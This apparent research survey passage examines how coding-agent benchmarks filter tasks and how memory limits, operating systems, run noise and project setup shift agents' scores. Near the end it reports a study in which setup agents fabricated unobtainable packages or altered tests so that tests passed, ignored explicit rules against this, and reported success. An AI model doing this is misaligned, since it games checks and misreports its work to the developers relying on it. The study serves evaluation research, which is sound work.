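Benchmark builders also add their own rules for selecting repositories and tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes only actively maintained projects, excludes the smallest edits and caps each repository at 100 tasks. Engineers refined each container until the project and its tests ran "out of the box". Older benchmarks had no cap on tasks per repository. The web framework Django accounts for 850 of the original SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). Deng and colleagues also point out that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

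Benchmark builders can also repair vague task descriptions instead of excluding the tasks. Deng and colleagues rewrote vague issues and added a list of requirements and the names of any functions that the tests expect. This keeps more tasks, but it gives agents information that few developers would write down. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

### How many candidates survive

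Li and colleagues counted the candidates left after each step. The survival rates in the last column follow from their counts.

| | Collected | Clear description | Builds | Test results readable | Fail-to-pass test | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 700 | 300 | 217 | 206 | 138 | 19.7% |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 1,300 | 493 | 439 | 405 | 219 | 16.8% |
| Java | 1,200 | 508 | 396 | 372 | 160 | 13.3% |
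| Rust | 1,300 | 585 | 422 | 342 | 171 | 13.2% |
| C/C++ | 2,200 | 997 | 822 | 710 | 253 | 11.5% |
| Windows tasks | 600 | 322 | 227 | 182 | 65 | 10.8% |
| C# | 1,400 | 437 | 402 | 383 | 136 | 9.7% |
| Python | 1,200 | 693 | 528 | (no such step) | 100 | 8.3% |

Python's last place is probably misleading. According to a footnote, the Python figures come from an older version of RepoLaunch, which read test results with fixed rules written for pytest, Python's usual testing tool. That version had no separate step for removing projects with unusual test output, so those projects probably dropped out at the last step. Li and colleagues call setting up Python projects on Linux "very trivial". The first column counts only pull requests that had already passed the first filter, so survival measured from everything developers do in these projects would be lower, by an unknown amount.

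Of the 8,100 candidate tasks outside Python and Windows, 1,077 passed every check. Among the 7,023 rejected, 68% failed the description check, 9% failed to build, 4% had test results that could not be read, and 19% yielded no fail-to-pass test. Environment problems account for a small share of these rejections partly because the description check comes first and removes so many candidates. Of the 3,320 candidates with clear descriptions, 27% were rejected because RepoLaunch could not build the project or read its test results. For Windows tasks, the share was 43%. Hardware may explain some of that gap, since each Windows machine had 16 gigabytes of memory and each Linux machine had a terabyte.

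Some build failures have causes other than an untidy project. In C and C++, 61% of failures were commands that ran out of time or memory, and Li and colleagues expect higher limits to fix most of these. Other builds failed because of dependencies that are ordinary in commercial software. About 10% of the failed C# builds and 9% of the failed Go builds needed a database or a Docker service beside the code, and 5% of the failed JavaScript and TypeScript builds needed a key for an outside service. In 10% to 21% of failures, depending on the language, the code was broken at the commit being built, and nobody could have built it without editing it. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled most of the failures.

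Most of the candidates that RepoLaunch rejected at the last step presumably had no test that detects the change. Li and colleagues ran the tool on tasks from existing benchmarks, all of which have fail-to-pass tests that people had checked, and it found those tests in 98 of the 107 cases that reached this step. At the same error rate, it would have wrongly rejected about 200 of the 2,418 candidates that reached the step in the six language groups, but it rejected 1,341. The tool may well make more mistakes, however, on rougher projects than on ones that earlier benchmark builders had already selected.

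A project that RepoLaunch can't build from scratch may still run well on the computer of a developer who has worked on it for years. The build filter therefore removes projects that are hard to set up from scratch, and these are a somewhat different group from the projects in which an agent would struggle. RepoLaunch succeeded more often with small repositories and very large ones than with those in between. The small ones have simple settings, and the researchers describe the very large ones as well documented and well maintained.

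Li and colleagues wanted to include macOS but left it out because they found no public macOS container image with a command line, which they attribute to Apple's policy. Any benchmark that depends on containers will have the same gap, though most voters in Gergely Orosz's poll write their code on macOS.

### Repeating the tests

Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSWE*, set a stricter stability check. Their benchmark has 500 Python-based tasks that go beyond fixing a bug in one repository, such as adapting a project to a new version of a package it depends on. An AI agent sets up each project in a container. The researchers then run the relevant tests five times, and they discard the task if the results vary, the setup is incomplete or the fail-to-pass tests do not behave as they should. For three of the four kinds of task they give rough counts:

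| Kind of task | Candidates | After environment and stability checks | After expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs information from another repository | 3,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Needs scientific or engineering knowledge | 800 | 200 | 72 |
| Adapts to an upgraded dependency | 7,000 | 1,000 | 178 |

About a quarter of the candidates in the first two rows passed the environment and stability checks, but only a seventh of the dependency upgrades did. Upgrades would be expected to cause more environment problems, so the checks may disproportionately exclude the tasks in which the environment matters most. The counts aren't enough to confirm this, because they combine failed builds, unstable tests and missing fail-to-pass tests.

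Requiring tests to pass all five runs also tends to exclude projects with large, slightly unreliable test suites. If a project has 20 relevant tests and each fails at random 5% of the time, the chance that all of them pass five times in a row is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Developers who work with such suites learn which failures to ignore, but an agent trained on stable tests may mistake a random failure for a real one.

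Chen and colleagues grade equally strictly. They copy the agent's changes into a fresh container, so nothing the agent installed or configured can affect the result. On a laptop, those side effects remain and can help or hurt.

### The kinds of change that remain

Filters also determine what sort of code change an agent has to make. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, began by looking for a benchmark of feature implementation and found that the available ones seemed to measure different things. They then compared 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks by measuring each task's reference patch, the change that the benchmark treats as the correct solution. They used three axes:

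- Spread is the share of the repository's directories that lie on the path to a changed file.
- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines. A patch that adds 30 lines and deletes 10 scores 0.75.
- Centrality combines how many import links the changed modules have, how often recent commits touched the same files, and how long and complex the changed functions are.

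Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two axes. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three axes, even though both consist mainly of bug fixes. The construction rules of the three feature benchmarks help explain their differences. FeatBench includes only pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any. FEA-Bench selects pull requests that add new components. FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines of working code and requires the agent to restore the functionality, so its reference patches consist almost entirely of additions. All three are labeled "feature implementation", but a team that maintains an old billing system would learn most from FeatBench.

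A benchmark's scores depend partly on the kinds of changes it includes. Shayanfar and colleagues ran six pairings of model and harness on all the tasks, and all six tended to solve changes with low spread and low centrality. The associations are modest (0.14 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, across all the measures), and the researchers did not adjust for more than half the tasks coming from FEA-Bench. Still, a company whose typical change touches heavily used modules in several directories should probably expect a lower success rate than a benchmark of single-file fixes suggests. All five benchmarks consist of Python tasks, so the pattern may differ in other languages.

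### Public and private code

Nearly all of these benchmarks use public code, while most professional developers work on code that their employer keeps private. SWE-Bench Pro allows the most direct comparison, because its maker, the data company Scale AI, bought code from startups and built 276 tasks from 18 private repositories alongside the 731 public ones. Deng and colleagues tested several models of 2025 on both sets in the same harness:

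| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The public scores in this table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues also publish higher public scores from runs with looser limits, including 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4. That is about 34 points above the model's private score of 9.1%, but most of the gap is due to the different limits, not the code. Morph, a company that sells AI models and search tools for coding agents, compares these two scores in a table. The capped scores are a better match for the private ones, and Scale Labs' results page, *SWE-Bench Pro*, uses them for Opus 4.1.

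Every model scored lower on private code, so absolute scores did not transfer. The ranking also changed, with Opus 4.1 moving from third to first, but the evidence for that change is weaker. With 276 tasks, the standard error of a score near 16% is about 2 points, and Opus 4.1 leads GPT-5 on private code by only 2.1 points.

The change in ranking is clearer for later models. On the public tasks, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 59.1% to 51.9%, and Scale Labs lists both results as runs of the same harness, mini-swe-agent. In Morph's September 2026 copy of Scale's private leaderboard, GPT-5.4 trailed by 43.4% to 47.1%. Each private score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so Opus 4.6 may not really be ahead on private code, but GPT-5.4's public lead was certainly a poor guide for buyers with private code.

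Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports on a smaller benchmark with more elaborate tasks. Specific Labs licenses production code from businesses and presumably gains if customers conclude that public benchmarks are not enough. In one task, the agent must repair invoicing that has stopped charging tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, others need a price from an outside tax service, and exempt customers pay nothing. The agent works with the code, test versions of the tax service and a ledger database. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the best result, 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI with 33.8%.

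These figures come from ten tasks. Specific Labs ran each of its eight pairings of model and harness eight times per task, for a total of 640 runs, or 80 per pairing. First and second place were four runs apart. The standard error of the top score is between 5 and 15 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Specific Labs also chose companies with strong engineering teams and many users, which selects for tidiness in a different way.

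Deng and colleagues attribute the lower private scores to the difficulty of navigating enterprise codebases. Other explanations fit the scores equally well, and which one is correct matters for predicting results elsewhere.

The private tasks may be harder. On the public set, every model failed more than 90% of the tasks from some repositories, while certain models solved over half the tasks from others. Replacing 11 repositories with 18 different ones could therefore change the average score a lot even if privacy had no effect. If only the mix of tasks differs, weighting by the right features could correct for it.

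Another possible explanation is that the models already know the public code. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on them, but the code, its documentation and years of discussion are still on the internet. Weighting results by size or language won't remove this advantage, because a model that has seen a project before has a better chance on the same task.

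The grading may differ too. A startup's tests may check less than a mature open-source project's, or require details that the task description omits. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered only the public tasks, and outsiders can't inspect the private ones.

Scale could separate some of these explanations using 858 further tasks that it holds back, which come from 12 other public repositories and were built in the same way. If models also score lower on these tasks, the choice of repositories explains part of the drop on private code. If they score as they do on the public set, familiarity or grading becomes a more likely explanation. Scale Labs has said it will not put results for these tasks on its public leaderboards.

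### Why builders filter anyway

Benchmark builders have good reason to be strict about which repositories and tasks they include, because a score means little if the grading is unreliable. If a project has 20 tests that each fail at random 5% of the time, a correct patch would pass all of them in a single run only 36% of the time. And without a fail-to-pass test, an agent that changed nothing could pass.

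Many broken tasks can remain even after strict filtering. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249. Some tests required details missing from the task description, others passed incomplete fixes, and some descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. According to OpenAI, these problems arise because people wrote the original issues and tests for colleagues they could discuss them with, so the parts don't always fit together as a self-contained task.

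Grading errors distort both agents' scores and the comparisons between them. Morph cites an audit by Datacurve, the maker of a rival benchmark, in which SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. If those rates applied equally to every agent, two agents that truly solve 60% and 50% of tasks would score about 49% and 42%. They would still rank in the same order, but the gap between them would shrink by about a third, from 10 percentage points to about 7.

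Li and colleagues add that separating setup from repair makes failures easier to interpret. They cite GitTaskBench, which gives agents raw repositories. There, 65% of attempts failed before the agent had a working environment, so a low score doesn't show whether the agent can fix code. They acknowledge that their own screening may introduce bias, but say that it is common practice and that nobody has found a better method.

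Each filter thus makes the grades more reliable but narrows the range of work they cover. In Li and colleagues' six language groups, 1,077 of the 3,320 candidates with clear descriptions became tasks. An agent that solves 40% of those tasks could solve anywhere from 13% to 81% of all 3,320 candidates, depending on how it does on the ones the filters removed. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the benchmark has no data to narrow the range. Shayanfar and colleagues warn that when companies build an evaluation from their own past changes, quietly dropping those that lack a written request or a test can make it easier than the work it should represent.

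Efforts to fix the grading can also make a benchmark less like a developer's environment. According to Morph, Scale released a second version of SWE-Bench Pro in September 2026 with 642 validated public tasks, which agents work on without a network connection. Agents therefore can't find the published fix online, but they also can't read a package's online documentation or download a missing dependency.

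## Experiments on computing resources, operating systems and dependencies

To restore some of the variety that benchmark builders filter out, researchers can give agents less memory, move them to Windows or hand them projects that nobody has set up. These experiments compare an agent's scores in two environments. The difference can be attributed to the environment only if it is larger than the difference between two runs in the same environment.

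### Variation between identical runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. They ran three models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of each token is. Each of these 12 configurations attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

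The highest of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 points above the lowest, depending on the configuration. In the R2E-Gym harness, for instance, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%. A temperature of zero should in theory make a model produce the same text every time, but the scores at that setting varied about as much. One cause is that rounding and request batching on the servers can change which token the model picks. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and from then on each agent reacts to its own commands and errors.

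Results on individual tasks vary much more between attempts than the totals do. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt in R2E-Gym. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so a developer learns little about the agent from the result of a single request.

If one pass through the benchmark has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a typical value in this study, the difference between two passes has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Chance alone can therefore easily produce a 4-point gap. Averaging several passes reduces this noise, but slowly. According to a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. For comparison,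 the two leading entries on SWE-bench Verified each solve 396 tasks, and six more are within 14 tasks of them, or 2.8 points (*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026)).

Some published scores also come from the best of several runs. For benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks, GitHub ran its Copilot harness and competing harnesses five times each and reported each harness's best result. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best run treats the harnesses alike but overstates the success rate a developer should expect.

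All three models in the 60,000 runs have downloadable weights, and the strongest solved about 64% of tasks, so the leading commercial models may vary less from run to run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports newer figures for seven models, each of which attempted 100 tasks five times. Rerunning an agent gave a margin of error of 0.4 to 1.9 points, while the choice of tasks gave one of 3.3 to 5.5 points.

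The margin of error when comparing two environments depends on whether the agent attempts the same tasks in both. If it does, the choice of tasks affects both scores, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between runs. If the tasks differ, the margin is larger because it also has to cover the choice of tasks. Experiments on memory have used the same tasks in each environment, but comparisons of Linux with Windows have used different ones.

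### Memory and time limits

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported an experiment that changed only computing resources. The company's engineers had noticed that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was how their servers enforced each task's recommended memory and processing power. Container software reserves a guaranteed allocation for each container and kills the container if it reaches a separate hard limit. The engineers' system had set both values to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory could end a run. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerates brief spikes.

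The engineers then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended values (1x) to no limit. They used the same Claude model, harness and tasks at every setting.

| Change in the limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1x to 3x | Fell from 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
| 3x to no limit | Fell from 2.1% to 0.5% | Rose by almost 4 points |
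| 1x to no limit | Fell from 5.8% to 0.5% | Rose by 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources prevents spurious crashes but hardly affects the score, because most of the agents that crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, extra resources help agents solve tasks. Success rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, so prevented crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the gain to methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

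In the task bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools and need far less memory.

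Memory could therefore be an effect modifier, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Anthropic found that the effect had the same direction across its own models but varied in size. It gives no figures for each model and has not rigorously tested other companies' models. The experiment does establish that resources can change the level of a score by up to 6 points on this benchmark.

The effect is smaller for ordinary bug fixes. On 227 SWE-bench problems, each attempted ten times, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. A company whose agents mostly edit Python libraries has less reason to worry about memory than one whose agents compile large programs. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any leaderboard gap below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

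None of the six settings reproduces the conditions on a laptop, where the agent shares memory with a browser and an editor. When memory runs short, a laptop usually moves data to its disk and slows down before it stops any program. The shortage might therefore slow the run rather than make it fail, and the slowdown matters only if the developer or the harness sets a time limit.

Benchmarks also differ in whether they penalize agents for using too much memory. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), whose 32 tasks ask agents to make programs faster, counts running out of memory or time as the agent's failure. It scored 768 runs and replaced others that failed for different reasons, including 215 in which the connection to the model failed and 126 with infrastructure faults. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, tells agents that they have 8 GB of memory but doesn't penalize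 them for exceeding the limit, because it doesn't enforce it.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, and Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's post, ran the calibration. They ran the tasks with ample headroom, then chose settings at which resources no longer affected the final scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, and most remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed its output limit.

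The maintainers also removed eight tasks and repaired 19, so a change in an agent's score between versions could have several causes. Under their new numbering system, any change in resources produces a new major version, and evaluators have to rerun every agent.

This calibration makes comparisons between models more reliable, but it means that nearly all the data now come from runs with enough memory and time. They cannot predict how often an agent will succeed on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, or when a developer stops it after 20 minutes. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and still timed out occasionally. A much shorter time limit would probably lower Sonnet 5's score more than Opus 5's.

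### The same patches on different processors

In some benchmarks, agents must make a program faster and are graded on its running time, which depends on the machine. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested whether the reference patches (the official solutions to such tasks) still count as improvements on different hardware. They replayed 740 of these patches from three benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine. No agent took part, so each patch was the same on every machine.

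All four machine types had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but the processors ranged from an Intel model that Google introduced in 2019 to an AMD model from 2025. Three rounds on each machine gave 12 replays per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
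| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

All but six of the patches ran successfully on every machine. The problem was the measured speed-ups, especially for SWE-Perf, where only 8% of tasks remained valid. SWE-Perf's running times varied the least of the three benchmarks, with a typical standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across replays. But its median patch barely changed the running time, so a small fluctuation could turn an improvement into a slowdown. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWE-Perf's workloads, which come from ordinary unit tests, don't put enough load on the code that the patch speeds up.

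GSO's patches typically halve running time, yet 63 of its 102 tasks failed the benchmark's own rule at least once. The main reason is probably that the rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, so one test below that threshold is enough to disqualify a task. SWE-fficiency requires only that the time saved exceed twice the standard deviation of the running time after the patch.

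A patch with a 95% chance of passing each replay would pass all 12 only 54% of the time, so some of the failures may have occurred without any change of machine. The totals don't separate these from failures caused by changing machines. Even so, an agent that matches a SWE-Perf reference patch on one machine may show no measurable gain on a developer's machine.

Pass/fail tests are usually less sensitive to the processor. For example, a correct fix to pylint's type-hint diagrams is correct on both Intel and AMD machines.

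### Linux and Windows

File paths, permissions, installed tools and the commands an agent has to use differ between operating systems. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reproduces a session in which an agent's first command failed because it joined two instructions with `&&`, which the user's version of PowerShell, a Windows command line, doesn't support.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OS-BENCH*, tested whether agents can carry a feature from one system to the other. Their benchmark contains 140 tasks from 111 projects in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust. In 91 tasks, a feature works on Windows and the agent has to make it work on Linux. The other 49 go in the opposite direction. The researchers built the tasks as follows:

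1. They selected popular projects that support both systems and ran each project's tests on both, recording which lines of code ran.
2. Lines that ran on only one system might be specific to that system. A language model and then human reviewers discarded lines that differed for unrelated reasons.
3. The researchers removed the code specific to the target system and asked the agent to restore the missing behaviour.
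4. They ran the agent's patch on both systems. It had to pass the required tests on the target without breaking any test that had passed on the other system.

Six models attempted the Linux tasks in three harnesses: SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenHands. None of the three harnesses can run in a Windows container, so the researchers ran the Windows tasks in Win-agent, which has tools similar to SWE-agent's.

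| Model | Linux targets, best harness | Linux targets, SWE-agent | Windows targets, Win-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26.4% | 25.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.2% | 18.7% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.1% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20.9% | 20.9% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.9% | 20.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 17.6% | 11.0% | 4.1% |

Opus 4.8 led on Linux targets and GPT-5.6-Sol on Windows targets, each by two tasks, so the change of leader is weak evidence. The models differed more strikingly in how far their scores fell from Linux to Windows. Sonnet 5 fell from 23.1% to zero, although its scores combine two runs, with a task counted as solved if either run succeeded.

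The harness accounts for part of the apparent loss on Windows. Every model scored lower on Windows targets than in its best Linux harness, but Sol scored slightly higher on Windows targets with Win-agent than on Linux with SWE-agent, which has similar tools.

The Linux and Windows tasks also differ in language. Go projects make up 22% of the Linux tasks and 37% of the Windows tasks, and no model solved more than 15% of the Go tasks in either set. If we use the transport formula to weight Sol's Windows results by the mix of languages in the Linux tasks, its success rate rises from 20.4% to 23.3%, close to its best Linux score of 24.2%. The same correction gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 20.2%, still about 6 points below its best Linux score. These estimates are rough, since the Windows set has only ten C# tasks and two in C or C++, and the tasks differ in more than language.

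The gap also depends on the definition of success. If a patch has to work only on the target system, the best scores are 54.9% for Linux and 26.5% for Windows, a gap of 28 points. Requiring the patch to work on both systems reduces the gap to 6 points. With Claude Code, Sol produced 50 patches that passed on Linux, but 28 of them had no confirmed pass when run on Windows. An agent working on Linux can't run the Windows version to see whether it has broken anything. Jin and colleagues caution that their figures don't identify the cause of each failure, and they attribute the Linux–Windows gap to tasks, models and harnesses together.

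SWE-bench-Live, which Li and colleagues extended with RepoLaunch, allows another comparison. Its Windows tasks are Windows-specific GitHub issues. The Linux scores below are averages over six equally weighted language groups.

| Model | Linux tasks, SWE-agent | Windows tasks, Win-agent | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 26.7% | −13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.8% | 21.7% | −13.1 |
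| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.4% | 30.0% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.0% | 20.0% | −6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.9% | 16.7% | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 22.7% | 20.0% | −2.7 |

Li and colleagues write that success rates fall on Windows for all the models, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better there and moved from third place to first. The released Windows set has 65 tasks, and the reported percentages fit a run on 60 of them. If so, Claude led GPT-5.5 by two tasks, and each score has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The ranking may well have changed, but the size of the change is very uncertain.

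The two sets of tasks also require different kinds of work. Li and colleagues found that many Windows tasks need fairly simple code, such as converting a file path from Unix to Windows format. Agents on Windows failed more often because they couldn't reproduce the problem or run the project. A lower Windows score may therefore reflect a harder environment despite easier programming, and a team whose Windows projects already run might get better results than these scores suggest.

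To measure the operating system's effect, an evaluator would need to run the same tasks on Linux and Windows with the same model and harness. This looks feasible because Win-agent works in both Linux and Windows containers, and many repairs don't depend on the operating system. No published study appears to have reported success rates from such an experiment.

The closest test of the operating system's effect is an informal experiment in Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026). Waldek Mastykarz, who works on coding agents at Microsoft, describes giving four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. When the prompt left the choice of technology open, several models chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The experiment shows that the operating system can change what an agent builds, but the article gives no success rates, so it doesn't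 show whether the operating system also affects how often the result works.

Mastykarz also describes how smaller features of the environment can affect agents. In one evaluation of whether agents prefer Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the test account was called "azureuser", so that name appeared in every file path. The agent picked Azure, and the team couldn't tell whether it would have done so without the name. Developers' machines often run a language server, a program that reports coding errors as someone types, and agents can use these reports to correct mistakes early. A bare container may not have one, which can make a benchmark task harder than the same task on a developer's machine.

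Evidence for macOS is even more limited. *MacAgentBench* (2026) runs 676 tasks across 25 applications on a virtual Mac inside a Docker container. It tests general desktop use rather than work on code repositories, but it suggests that a macOS coding benchmark is technically feasible. GitHub compares harnesses on Windows using Win-Hill, an internal benchmark of tasks in Windows containers, but publishes the results only as a chart, with no matching Linux runs.

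### Failure to set up and failure to solve

Much of the trouble on Windows arose before agents began the repair, and the same happens on Linux when nobody has prepared the container. Li and colleagues report that 65% of attempts on GitTaskBench, a benchmark of raw repositories, failed at setup. Unless agents could solve some tasks without a working environment, they could have finished at most about 35% on average, however good they were at programming.

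Newer models are better at setting up projects. Li and colleagues had SWE-agent and their own RepoLaunch set up the projects for 152 tasks from existing benchmarks. A project counted as built if its existing tests could run. A stricter check required a complete build, a reliable rebuild after an edit and correct identification of the task's fail-to-pass tests.

| Setup agent and model | Built | Passed the stricter check |
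|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | 95 (62.5%) | 48 (31.6%) |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 5 | 124 (81.6%) | 80 (52.6%) |
| RepoLaunch, GPT-5 | 120 (78.9%) | 98 (64.5%) |
| RepoLaunch, Claude Sonnet 5 | 138 (90.8%) | 127 (83.6%) |

The stricter check requires more than most developers need, since it includes writing a program that reads the test results, but projects from existing benchmarks are probably easier to set up than most.

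The researchers also changed one feature at a time and kept the projects the same. When RepoLaunch with GPT-5 started from a bare Linux system instead of an image with the right language tools, its build rate fell from 78.9% to 67.1%. Without web search, it fell to 71.7%. On a set of 200 Windows tasks, the same changes lowered the rate from 60.5% to 46.0% and 51.5%, respectively. These results are directly relevant to company laptops with few tools or restricted internet access, though they cover only setup.

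Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks once the project works and none otherwise, and that tasks are no harder in projects that are difficult to set up. Its overall success rate is then 60% of its setup success rate.

| Setup success | Where the rate comes from | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | A prepared container | 60% |
| 83.6% | RepoLaunch with Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% |
| 52.6% | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% |
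| 35% | GitTaskBench | 21% |

Multiplying the setup rate by the solve rate can also reverse a ranking. On a benchmark with prepared containers, an agent that solves 60% of tasks would rank above one that solves 50%. But if the first agent sets up 52.6% of projects and the second sets up 83.6%, the first would solve 32% of tasks overall and the second 42%.

An agent can make some repairs without running the project, because it can find the fault by reading the code. If the agent with the 52.6% setup rate also solved 20% of the tasks in projects it couldn't get to run, its overall success rate would rise from 32% to 41%.

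The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as a successful setup. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reviews several benchmarks that define success differently. On EnvBench's Python projects, a fixed script had a failure rate of 28.6%, compared with 5.8% for an agent using GPT-4o. But EnvBench checks for missing packages by analysing the code without running it. When the developers of SetupX, a newer system, tested this measure, 90% of repositories passed the static check, but only 38% passed when a program tried to load the packages.

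On 100 Python projects from EnvBench, SetupX scored 92% and Claude Code 73%. Agents can also misjudge their own setups. DeployBench uses a hidden test to check whether an agent can run an experiment from a research paper. Of 181 failures, 102 occurred because the agent stopped too early, after checks that didn't cover the whole task.

### Invented and undeclared dependencies

Tests can pass even when the agent hasn't properly set up the repository. In a project at Uppsala University, Matter built four small repositories that each required a package the agents couldn't legitimately obtain. For example, one package was on a private server that required a password, and another was available only inside a company's network. Every pass was a fabrication, because the tests could pass only if the agent created a fake package or altered the tests.

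With the model Qwen3.5 Plus, SetupX fabricated the missing package in all 16 runs that had no rule against doing so. When Matter added an explicit prohibition to the prompt, SetupX still fabricated the package in 15 of 24 runs. It did so in 21 of 24 runs when the rule appeared only in the repository's instructions for contributors, which many agents never opened. In the first trials without a rule, both SetupX and another setup system, Repo2Run, reported success even though the agents had created fake packages.

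Neither Qwen3.5 Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna fabricated anything in 16 runs with a simple harness that Matter wrote for the study, which gave agents a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report that setup was impossible. The study was small and tested specialised setup agents, so its rates may not apply to Claude Code or Codex CLI on a company's project. But packages behind a password or firewall are common in companies, while an agent in a prepared container has no reason to fabricate a package. A company that judges agents only by whether tests pass could count these fabrications as successes.

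Agents can also produce code that works on one machine and fails on another. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) asked three coding agents to write complete projects in four languages. They compared the packages an agent declared, the packages the installation added and the packages the program loaded. If the program loads a package the agent never declared, the project may run on a developer's laptop because the package is already there, but fail on a colleague's clean machine.

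Vangala and Malik started each project in a clean container, where a missing package causes a visible error, and then let the agent repair the project. They found that agents left needed packages out of their declarations and included unnecessary ones, and that newer agents did no better than older ones. For identical tasks, agreement between agents on which packages to use was as low as 7%. A project's later setup problems can therefore depend on which agent wrote it, though different choices aren't necessarily errors, since two libraries can do the same job equally well. The tasks required no outside services or passwords, so the study doesn't cover the private packages that led Matter's agents to fabricate.

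## Experiments on faulty, cluttered and changing workspaces

Experiments on memory limits and operating systems compare runs that start in different environments. On a developer's machine, the environment can also change while the agent is working. For example, a login may expire, a download may fail halfway, or a colleague may merge an edit to a file the agent has already read, leaving the agent to work from an outdated version.

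### Continuing the same run twice

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, measured the effect of such changes by saving a run partway through and continuing it in two ways:

1. The agent starts an ordinary repository task from SWE-bench Verified or one of two similar benchmarks that cover more languages.
2. After a set number of actions, the evaluation software pauses the agent and saves the files, the available tools and the conversation so far.
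3. The software restores this state and lets the agent carry on as if nothing had happened.
4. It restores the same state again, makes one change that matters to the task, and lets the agent carry on from there.
5. The evaluator grades each continuation against the requirements in force when it ends.

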